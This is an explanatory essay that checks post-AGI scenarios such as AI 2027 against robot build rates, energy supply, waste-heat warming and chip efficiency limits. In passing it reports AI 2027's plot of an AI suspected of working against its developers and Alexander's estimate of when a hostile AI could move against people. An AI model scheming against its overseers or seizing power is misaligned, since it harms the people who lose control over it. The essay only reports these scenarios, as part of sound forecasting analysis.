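# Testing post-AGI scenario timelines against physical limits and build rates

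## What these scenarios claim and what a physical test can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Forecasters, philosophers and the head of at least one AI company have written accounts of the years after it arrives. Many make physical claims, often with dates, such as millions of robots, a power supply many times today's, or an end to most diseases. Robots and power plants have mass, occupy land and give off heat, and new medicines have to work in living bodies, so anyone can check these claims against physics and against how fast industries and laboratories have worked in the past. The check applies whenever AGI arrives, because it estimates how much physical change can fit into the years that follow.

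### Robots, power and medicine

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027. During 2028 in the scenario, the United States and China open special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month. By 2035 the robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun. Writers on the subject call this kind of growth an industrial explosion, meaning that physical production grows rapidly once automated factories and robots can make more of themselves.

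The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that humanity could raise its primary energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. Nearer-term claims about power are smaller and include dates. For instance, the AI developer Anthropic expects the United States to need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028.

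The third example is from medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, and he says his list of cures is not based on a rigorous method. The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" exists. He uses that term for something well beyond the minimum for AGI: millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed.

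The claim of a million robots a month has a calendar date, Amodei's cures have an interval counted from a starting event, and the hundredfold energy supply has no date. To compare these claims, a tester has to turn each into an interval after AGI. For *AI 2027*, that interval is about one year, from December 2027 to the end of 2028.

### The units

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or delivers energy, and energy is the total over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power. If Anthropic's 50 GW ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 438 terawatt-hours of energy. Power plants rarely run at full power, so engineers use the capacity factor, which is a plant's average output divided by its maximum. At a capacity factor of 25%, it takes 200 GW of plants to supply a steady 50 GW.

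A stock is the amount that exists at a given time, such as all the robots now working, and a flow is the amount an industry adds or removes over a period, such as a year. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* are a flow. A year at that rate would add 12 million robots to the stock if none broke down. How that rate compares with current production depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It also made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, or more than 2.5 million a month.

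The doubling time of a quantity growing continuously at a rate *g* per year is 0.693/*g* years, so a quantity growing 10% a year doubles roughly every seven years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. A stock and its yearly output can have very different doubling times, and the literature mixes them freely. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published as a rough research note, puts the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots at six years. Denain and Rivière put the doubling time for humanoids at six months, which is consistent with the first figure because it measures the yearly output of one small and very new category of robot.

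Build time runs from breaking ground to working output. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months to reach trial production, according to Denain and Rivière. Queue time is the wait for a supplier's slot, a permit or a grid connection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from medicine. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may help explain why the meeting on the first COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Lead time is build time plus queue time, from order to delivery. If a factory waits two years for a grid connection and then takes eight months to build, its lead time is 32 months. An AI that halved the build time would cut the lead time only to 28 months.

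Build time is also different from doubling time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a toy case in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote 75% of their capacity to doing so. The stock of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half. The gap between build time and doubling time widens as owners divert more output to consumer goods or weapons.

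A physical floor is the shortest time, or the smallest energy, that a process can need under known physics, chemistry or biology. Amodei accepts that such floors may exist for large projects. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments must wait for earlier results, so developing a cancer cure may take a minimum amount of time that extra intelligence cannot shorten.

### Limit, rate and order

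A limit test checks whether physics allows a scenario's end state, regardless of when the scenario says it will arrive. This can take very little arithmetic, as with MacAskill and Moorhouse's energy claim. Human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to 1%. Oceans cover about 71% of the planet, so all the sunlight on about 1.4% of them would be enough, which agrees with the paper's "less than 2%". Deserts cover a much smaller area, so the share of desert needed would be several times larger. The figure assumes perfect collectors, and panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would need five times the area. A full limit test would also check whether the planet can shed the resulting heat and whether enough material exists for the collectors.

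Forethought applies the same method to robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight strike the Earth. If robots were as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each, 5% of that sunlight could run about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) of them. This estimate excludes the energy needed to make the robots.

A rate test calculates how fast a quantity must grow from today's stock or flow to reach the claimed figure by the claimed date, then compares that rate with a standard, which can be historical. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models the growth of AI data centres on past waves of technology adoption, and its most aggressive case adds 83.7 GW of demand to the US grid by 2030. Denain and Rivière use wartime production. American output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year after it.

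The other possible standard is to count what production needs, such as factory floor, workers and parts, and compare it with what suppliers can provide. Denain and Rivière also do this, and their count gives somewhat lower humanoid output in 2030 than the wartime comparison. I expect that to be common, because a growth rate borrowed from another industry doesn't show which component will run out first.

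An order test checks whether a scenario's steps, taken in sequence, can be finished before its date. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and it sets the earliest possible finish. Denain and Rivière, for example, imagine a surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output at the end of 2030. Building factories takes up much of 2028, so the humanoid industry has only about two of those three years at full speed. Training the workforce adds no time because it can happen during construction.

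A scenario can therefore pass the rate test on every item and still fail the order test. Its writer can also shorten the path by removing a step. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI first converts existing factories, then uses the robots they make to build new ones. Such conversions happen in practice, as when Ford refitted its Louisville plant for electric vehicles in eight to ten months. The order test then has to cover the steps of conversion, which needs its own parts and machine tools and has its own delays.

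### Four possible results

Applied to a claim together with its date, the tests can give four results:

1. Impossible under known physics. The end state breaks a physical limit, or the date leaves less time than the physical floor.
2. Faster than any precedent. Physics allows the claim, but no comparable industry has grown or built at the pace it needs.
3. Possible only on stated assumptions. The numbers work if certain conditions hold that do not hold today, for example robots as dexterous as people or permits granted at once.
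4. Consistent with the record. Comparable industries have kept up the required pace, starting from a similar size.

A scenario can receive several of these, one for each claim it makes. A claim can also be both faster than any precedent and possible on stated assumptions, in which case the tester has to find the assumption that accounts for the extra speed.

The last result specifies a similar size because small numbers are easier to double. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, so a claim that needs a two-year doubling at a comparable scale has ordinary precedents. Denain and Rivière warn against reading the humanoids' six-month doubling the same way. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

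By the scenario writers' argument, a lack of precedent should count less against a claim than it would in an ordinary forecast. Every historical growth rate comes from an economy in which people did the physical work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human labour eventually limited output as machines accumulated. If robots remove that limit, the historical rates no longer cap growth. The argument is fair, but it applies only to delays caused by labour, not to the time concrete takes to cure or cells take to divide. A writer who uses it should explain which steps get faster and by how much.

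Different stated assumptions also explain some apparent disagreements between estimates. Forethought estimates about a year for the first doubling of automated robots, assuming that AI can move robots as well as people move their own bodies and that AI labour to direct them is cheap and plentiful. Denain and Rivière assume throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Their slower estimates cover the period before robots do much of the work, so they are compatible with Forethought's, and a complete timeline needs both.

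### Possible, likely and on time

A claim that passes all three tests is possible but may still be unlikely, because people may choose not to build the thing or may build it slowly. Physical tests cannot settle disagreements about how fast people will build, such as the one between the economist Tyler Cowen and Amodei. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because he thinks human imperfections and existing institutions and laws are tighter constraints than Amodei does.

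Long chains of events lower the odds further. If a scenario needs five things to happen, each with an independent 80% chance, the whole has a chance of about 33%. Kokotajlo and colleagues are open about this and call their story one of many possible futures. The year in the title was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

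Some scenarios are not presented as likely. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that governments delay superintelligence to 2040. The five futures in CFG's *The future of AI* are meant to help policymakers test their plans, though CFG also chose them for plausibility. The physical tests apply equally to these scenarios, since a plan is bad if it requires factories that can't be built.

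A scenario can get its dates wrong and still be right about what happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates the bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as computing power, from those that slow automation, such as factory build times and regulation. Physical tests of robots and power plants bear mostly on automation. If they show that a factory programme needs six years where the scenario allows one, the AI may still arrive on schedule, with the robots following later. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed lags of a few years in research would delay the century of progress in a decade that they describe, without preventing it.

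A later AGI date also makes the same physical claim easier to meet, because ordinary industry keeps growing until then and the expansion starts from a larger base. For example, Denain and Rivière's trend would take humanoid output from 16,000 in 2025 to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 without AGI.

One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* accepts that robots will broadly replace human workers but allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Alexander's post gives 2030 as the earliest point at which a hostile AI could move against people, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the robots take 15 years, that point would come later.

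## Turning a scenario into quantities

Writers usually tell a scenario as a story, but the limit, rate and order tests need numbers. Converting one into the other takes five steps:

1. List every claim about the physical world, including any in footnotes and appendices. Skip claims about software, politics or share prices.
2. Give each claim a unit, and decide whether it describes a stock or a flow.
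3. Give each claim a start date, an end date and a place. The start is when physical work begins, which may be months after AGI.
4. Note what the writer left out, such as the mass of a robot, and choose an assumption to fill each gap.
5. Calculate what the claim implies in tonnes, watts, land or growth per year, and check whether the claims agree with each other.

*AI 2027* is a good text to practise on, because its writers tried to be quantitative and their footnotes explain several of the figures.

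### The claims and their dates

The story splits in autumn 2027, when researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain suspect that their best AI is working against them. The company keeps using the AI in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending it shuts the AI down and trains more transparent successors. Each ending has its own claim about robots, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

In the race ending, the special economic zones are "producing a million new robots per month" by the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, output in February 2028 is "projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year". This date is earlier, but the claim is weaker because it is a forecast within the story, and no later passage gives the output that factories actually reached. According to a footnote, the million is the total for humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment.

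The table below sorts the main physical claims. The first, fourth, fifth and sixth rows come from the race ending, and both endings include a version of the claim in the last row.

| Claim | Amount | Dates in the story | Place | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot output, race ending | 1 million a month | during 2028 to end of 2028 | zones in the US and China | types, mass, power draw, split between countries |
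| Robot output, slowdown ending | 1 million a month | February to mid-2028 | apparently the US | share of each type |
| Growth of the zones' economy | doubles in about a year or less | from 2028, no end date | the zones | whether output, value or machines double |
| Spread of robots and factories | old zones, new zones and "large parts of the ocean" full | late 2029 to early 2030 | worldwide | area |
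| Factories and solar panels on prairies and icecaps | no figure | about three months in 2030 | worldwide | area, gigawatts |
| Material launched into orbit around the Sun | trillions of tons | 2030 to 2035 | space | source, launch energy |
| Medicine | cures for most diseases | by the end of 2029 | worldwide | which diseases, length of trials |

The zones are places where "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". Waiving red tape removes the wait for permits but not the wait for a slot in a supplier's production schedule. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give the number of zones, their size or their power supply.

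Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a zone economy would have "a doubling time of about a year" if it had to supply itself. They expect the actual time to be shorter, because the zones can buy from the ordinary economy and strip it for parts. They expect this help to matter most at the start and to fade as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers. They don't give the shorter figure, but an appendix describes growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 30, over a few years. Starting from an economy that doubles every 20 years, that implies a doubling time of roughly seven to eight months. Output would then about triple each year instead of doubling.

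Choosing the start date takes some judgement. The race ending's one-year interval starts in December 2027, but OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, when it releases a cheap model that outperforms its typical employee. Counting from that announcement gives 17 months. The physical work starts later than either date. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain begins buying and converting car factories in February 2028, four or five months before the middle of the year. A rate test should count from the start of the physical work, since no factory floor changes before then.

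### Tonnes, watts and growth

*AI 2027* gives neither a mass nor a power draw for its robots. The estimates here use a 60 kg humanoid that draws 500 watts, averaged over day and night. A year's output of 12 million robots would weigh 720,000 tonnes. American factories build about a million cars a month, or 24 million tonnes a year at two tonnes each, so the robots would weigh 3% as much. If one unit in ten were a two-tonne vehicle instead, the year's output would weigh about 3 million tonnes.

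The weights also help check an unexplained increase in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting 10% of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, one for each car the factories now make. They then project a million a month without showing how they got there. By weight, the same factories make 200,000 tonnes of cars a month, equal to 3.3 million humanoids, so the million falls between the one-for-one figure and the weight-based one. Neither of those two figures is a reliable guide to what a converted factory could make, since a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car.

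Electricity use depends on how many robots exist, so the first step is to convert the monthly production rate into a total. Suppose output in the race ending climbs steadily from zero in mid-2028 to a million a month in December. About 3 million robots then exist at the end of the year, and they draw 1.5 GW. If monthly output doubles over 2029, another 17 million are built that year. The 20 million robots at the end of 2029 would draw about 10 GW, assuming none had broken down. By comparison, the web version of *AI 2027* puts the peak power of all the world's AI at 38 GW in 2026. If one robot in ten were a machine tool drawing 10 kilowatts, the 20 million units would draw nearly 30 GW. These figures cover only running the robots, not making them.

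Denain and Rivière estimate about 16,000 humanoids for 2025, so reaching 12 million a year would take a 750-fold increase. To do that between mid-2025 and the end of 2028, output would have to multiply by 6.6 each year, or by 9.1 to meet the slowdown ending's date of mid-2028. Most of the increase would come after AGI. If output followed Denain and Rivière's trend and reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, it would still have to grow 60-fold in the next twelve months, or in six months for the earlier date.

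This is much faster than the doubling time of the zones' economy, but the two figures describe different processes. The rise to a million a month comes mainly from converting existing factories, which Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine happening about five times faster than the conversions of the Second World War. The doubling time describes growth once robots help build new factories. A tester needs both numbers and should not use one to check the other.

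Claims about land can be checked against claims about robots. With a doubling time of seven to eight months instead of a year, the robot stock at the end of 2029 is about 25 million rather than 20 million. Spread over just 1% of the ocean, that is six or seven robots per square kilometre. So either something else, perhaps factories and solar panels, fills "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, or the robots multiply far faster than the stated doubling time. The appendix mentions doubling times of a few weeks, and even half a day for something like engineered algae, but gives no dates for them.

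Dividing the tonnage in the claim about space by the time allowed gives a launch rate. If "trillions of tons" means at least two trillion, launched over the five years from 2030 to 2035, the rate is at least 400 billion tons a year, or more than a billion tons a day.

### A scenario with later dates

romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, puts the arrival of superhuman AI coders in January 2033, nearly six years later than in *AI 2027*. The writer, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, also worked on the earlier scenario. In this one, about 10,000 homes in San Francisco have a household robot in late 2029, and China has ten times as many. By the first half of 2032, China has 200 million robots of all kinds and makes 100 million a year, while the United States has 40 million. About a tenth of them work in homes and the rest in industry or construction.

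In *AI 2027* the robots follow superintelligence, but in this scenario hundreds of millions of them exist before AI can fully automate coding, let alone all cognitive work. Most of the build-out therefore happens before AGI and has to be tested as ordinary industrial growth, with people running the factories.

That growth is still steep. The story starts from about 300,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, so reaching 100 million a year by 2032 requires a 330-fold rise, or slightly more than a doubling every year for eight years. Household robots in China go from about 100,000 to 20 million in two and a half years. That is a factor of 8 a year, about as fast as humanoids grow in *AI 2027*.

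At the end of one of the story's two branches, China trains a superintelligence in June 2035 and puts it in charge of nearly a billion robots. By late 2035 this robot economy doubles in a month. The first doubling would require about a billion new robots, which at 60 kg each would weigh about 60 million tonnes, more than 80 times the yearly tonnage calculated for *AI 2027*. The story gives no end date for the doubling, which matters because twelve monthly doublings would multiply the number of robots by 4,096.

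I would not treat these figures as a forecast. romeo wrote the scenario in three days and describes the robotics part as mostly intuition. That part assumed robots would learn in AI-generated video worlds, and romeo now thinks other sources of training data are more plausible.

### Common mistakes

The first mistake is to confuse a rate with a total. A reader who takes "a million a month by the end of 2028" to mean that 12 million robots exist by then overstates the stock about fourfold, assuming the steady climb described above. The same mistake distorts comparisons between scenarios. Comparing the stock of 200 million robots in 2032 with the 12 million a year in *AI 2027* gives a ratio of about 17, while comparing yearly outputs gives about 8.

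Estimating a count from total spending can cause the same problem. romeo gets 200 million robots by dividing $400 billion, which it treats as roughly what China has spent since 2024, by a price of $2,000 each. But robots cost about $20,000 each in 2024, so the earlier ones used up more of the money, and dividing by the latest price gives too many. If buyers paid $4,000 on average, they got 100 million.

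Another mistake is to count specialised machines as humanoids. The 750-fold increase calculated above holds only if all of the million are humanoids, which the slowdown ending rules out. Another footnote in that ending describes many of the new robots as immobile and closer to machine tools, and the story also includes drones and missiles among the machines built for war. Building 12 million a year is a 40-fold increase over the 300,000 industrial robots that China installed in 2024, but no increase over the wheeled robots that Denain and Rivière count. A fair test splits the million into types and gives each its own baseline. Since the text doesn't provide the split, the tester should try several.

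People also mistake a modal date for a median, though the two can be years apart. Suppose someone puts 10% on AGI before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a note on this point to the web version "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built.

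The scenario combines a modal start date with a median estimate of how long AI takes to reach superintelligence. During 2027 in the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that pace roughly their median guess, and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If it were five times slower, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and, with the robot programme unchanged, production would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2032.

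## How much energy use the Earth can bear

Robots, chips and factories turn almost all the energy they use into heat. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it to space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. Testing a scenario's power supply against this limit therefore means estimating how much warming the extra heat would cause and comparing it with what people and ecosystems can stand.

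### The heat balance

The Earth receives 174,000 terawatts (TW, or thousands of GW) of sunlight. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of it, and the air, land and sea absorb the rest, about 122,000 TW. The planet radiates almost the same amount back to space as infrared light. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts human energy use at 633 exajoules (633 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year. That is an average of 20 TW, or about one part in 6,000 of the absorbed sunlight.

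The Earth has no fixed limit on how much heat it can radiate, but it must warm to radiate more. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is measured in kelvin (K) from absolute zero. To radiate 1% more heat, the Earth's temperature must therefore rise by about 0.25%. Its surface averages 288 K (15 °C), so this is a warming of about 0.7 °C.

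In a peer-reviewed study of how long a planet stays habitable as its energy use grows, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, turn the law into a formula. With *Q* as the added heat and *F* as the absorbed sunlight, it reads:

ΔT = 288 K × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

For 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while climate simulations for the United States and western Europe in 2100 give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

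The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. A comparison with carbon dioxide gives a rough correction. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, according to the blog post *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Heat equal to one per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, so in proportion it would cause about 1.8 °C of warming.

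### Which sources add heat

Using coal, gas and uranium heats the planet directly by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. In 2005 this heat came to 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. That was about 1% of the effect of the greenhouse gases people had emitted. Balbi and Lingam give 0.04 watts per square metre for all energy use in 2022, against 2.7 for greenhouse gases. In a scenario that runs on gas, carbon dioxide would therefore cause problems long before direct heat did.

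The heat is also uneven. UCAR estimates that energy use in the continental United States released 0.39 watts of heat per square metre in 2005, 14 times the world average. If automated industry there used 100 TW, five times what the whole world uses now, it would release about 12 watts per square metre. Winds would carry much of that heat away, but the region would still warm well before the global average temperature changed much.

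Sunlight that satellites collect and beam down also adds heat, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight, and the electricity only moves that heat to wherever people use it. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected but the darker panels absorb. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels with perfect conversion would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supply.

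Real panels convert much less, which makes the comparison less favourable. The extra heat per watt of electricity is the ground's reflectivity minus the panel's, divided by the panel's efficiency. The solar rows in this table assume a panel that reflects 10% of the light and converts 20%, with typical reflectivities for each surface.

| Source of one watt of electricity | Extra heat for the planet |
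|---|---|
| Gas or nuclear plant, 40% efficient | 2.5 watts |
| Sunlight collected in space | at least 1 watt |
| Panel on open ocean (reflects 6%) | slightly below zero |
| Panel on grassland (20%) | 0.5 watts |
| Panel on bright desert (35%) | 1.25 watts |
| Panel on fresh snow (80%) | 3.5 watts |

The figures for bright surfaces are upper estimates, since the atmosphere absorbs some of the light that the ground reflects or sends it back to the ground. Location still matters a great deal in *AI 2027*, where factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps in 2030. The panels would add little heat on the prairies, but on fresh snow they could add more heat than nuclear plants of the same output.

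### Counting the doublings

One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,220 TW, or 61 times present energy use, so reaching that level would take about six doublings. World energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. At that rate, six doublings take about 190 years. They would take six years if energy use doubled every year, which is roughly the pace Forethought tentatively estimates for self-replicating robots.

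The table applies Balbi and Lingam's formula to energy sources that add all their heat to the planet. It shows the warming the planet would eventually reach if energy use then stayed constant.

| Doublings from today | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming, without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1% | 0.75 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 2% | 1.5 °C |
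| 8 | 5,120 TW | 4% | 3 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 8% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 67% | 39 °C |

Balbi and Lingam take two warming thresholds from earlier research. Fast warming of about 6 °C, which might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, would come after about nine doublings of energy use. Warming of about 42 °C, at which the planet could start losing its water to space, would come after about twelve. They also cite a 12 °C threshold, reached after about ten doublings, at which large areas would become too hot for people and most other mammals.

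The best-known earlier estimate is a 2008 article by Eric Chaisson. Balbi and Lingam report its result as 10 °C of warming in 350 years if energy trends continue, while *Limits to Clean Energy* reports it as 450 years at 1% growth. By the formula, 10 °C takes just under ten doublings of energy use, or about 340 years at 2% growth and 680 years at 1%. The 350-year figure fits 2% growth, but the 450-year figure looks too short for 1%.

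Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet loses its habitability within about 1,000 years of the start of industrialisation if energy use grows 1% a year. They stress that this result depends little on the details, because the time needed to reach a given level of energy use grows only with the logarithm of that level. Cutting waste heat tenfold delays any threshold by 3.3 doublings, which take 230 years at 1% growth but little more than three years if energy use doubles annually.

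Nachtrieb and Smith reach a much earlier date, calculating that 15% annual growth in energy demand would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before that. In the formula, 15% growth produces 12 °C of warming after 47 years. But Nachtrieb and Smith take the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15%, and apply it to all energy use from the first year. By their figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 50 GW. At 15% growth a year, AI would need about 40 years to reach today's total energy use of 20 TW.

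The six-year estimate for annual doubling needs the same correction, because it assumes that all human energy use doubles from the start. An automated economy would begin much smaller. The 20 million robots calculated above for the end of 2029 in *AI 2027* draw about 10 GW, and going from 10 GW to 1,220 TW takes 17 doublings. Counting factories and data centres as well might raise the starting point to 100 GW, but reaching 1,220 TW would still take between 13 and 14 doublings.

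### Testing the claims about solar power

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough research note, estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, to 60,000 TW, or half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Getting that much energy from nuclear plants or from space would warm the planet by about 30 °C.

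Ground panels would warm the planet less, but still too much. If they reflected 10% of the light and converted the rest to electricity, they would add about 13,000 TW of heat, because the planet now reflects 30% on average. That would warm the planet by 7 or 8 °C. To avoid this, builders would have to keep the Earth as reflective as it is now, for example by laying out white surfaces elsewhere.

Forethought's figure of 60,000 TW would also be hard to reach as usable power. Roughly 95,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, so panels covering the whole planet would have to convert almost two thirds of it to electricity. The best laboratory cells convert less than half. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a more practical figure of about 6,000 TW from solar systems on all the world's land. That is 300 times present energy use but a tenth of Forethought's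 figure, mostly because it leaves out the oceans and assumes ordinary efficiency.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's hundredfold increase, to 2,000 TW, is much easier to accommodate. If nuclear plants supplied it, the formula gives 1.2 °C of warming, or nearly 3 °C with feedbacks. Solar panels on dark ocean would add almost no heat, so the increase would stay within the limit if they supplied the energy. Forethought's hundred trillion robots would draw 10,000 TW, and running them on anything but ground solar would cause almost 6 °C of warming by the same formula.

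These results partly support the 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which argues that physical limits are too distant to stop explosive growth early on. Heat would not block the first few doublings. How soon it becomes a limit after that depends on the energy source, which the scenarios rarely specify.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Two 2026 papers claim that the heat limit is already close. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's capacity to shed heat will be the main constraint on AI in the coming decades. They are right that computing turns electricity into heat, and broadly right that solar and wind power redirect existing heat while fossil and nuclear power add new heat. But they assume an absolute ceiling on the heat the planet can shed, without giving a figure. The Stefan–Boltzmann law sets no such ceiling, so any limit depends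 on how much warming people are willing to accept.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu start from the international goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C and assume that 0.3 °C remains. They multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, and get a buffer of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the buffer would last 6.5 years.

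The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are doubtful. They imply warming of 0.46 °C per decade, while most estimates of the current rate are nearer 0.3 °C, probably because much of the heat sinks into the deep ocean. At that rate, the assumed 0.3 °C buffer would last ten years. But several estimates put long-term warming close to 1.4 °C already, which leaves a smaller buffer. These errors partly cancel, and many climate scientists expect warming to pass 1.5 °C around 2030. That would be serious, but the calculation doesn't establish Zhu and Zhu's claim that ecosystems collapse at that point.

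The countdown also has almost nothing to do with waste heat. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts the heat people release directly at about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. Greenhouse gases cause most of the rest. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main driver, but their equation for the imbalance includes only human and AI waste heat, minus the savings from AI.

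They suggest that unchecked AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years, but they don't estimate how much heat AI would release. To exhaust their buffer in five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 TW, ten times all present human energy use. Starting from 50 GW, its power use would have to grow more than eightfold every year and end above 2,000 TW.

Their heat capacity can also be used to estimate how far warming would lag behind a fast build-out. Suppose total energy use doubled every year from 20 TW, with none of it from ground solar. By the time energy use reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, people would have released about 5.7 × 10²² joules, enough to warm the planet by only 0.12 °C. The surface would probably warm somewhat more, since heat released so quickly has less time to mix into the ocean. Most of the eventual warming would come over the following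 decades, so an economy growing this fast could overshoot a safe level of energy use by several doublings before the measured warming made this clear.

### How much time better chips buy

More efficient chips do the same computing with less heat, but physics sets a minimum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Zhu and Zhu put today's logic gates at about 100,000 times this minimum.

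Forethought measures the gap for whole calculations instead. A basic arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a chip working at Landauer's minimum could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, leaving room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. The gap is wider than for single gates, probably because a real chip switches many gates for each operation and uses energy to move data. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

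The energy efficiency of current kinds of chips could improve only about 200-fold, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought cites. That would offset 7.6 doublings in computing demand, while the full three-million-fold gain would offset about 21. If demand quadrupled every year, it would use up the 200-fold gain in less than four years and the full gain in about eleven. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that such demand has no natural saturation point, because AI that reasons in many steps can keep using more computing to perform better.

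If all 1,220 TW allowed by the heat limit went to today's chips, they could do about 10²⁸ operations a second. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. By that measure, the chips would match about 12 trillion human brains, or some 1,500 for every person alive.

Physical work has much less room for efficiency gains, because good electric motors already turn about 90% of their electricity into motion. The heat from robots and vehicles will therefore grow almost in proportion to the work they do.

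## Materials and the energy needed to make them

The heat limit leaves room for several doublings of energy use, but people or robots must first mine and refine the materials for the panels, machines and factories. To check whether enough material is available, a tester multiplies the tonnes in one unit by the number of units, then compares the total with the world's annual output and with what remains in the ground.

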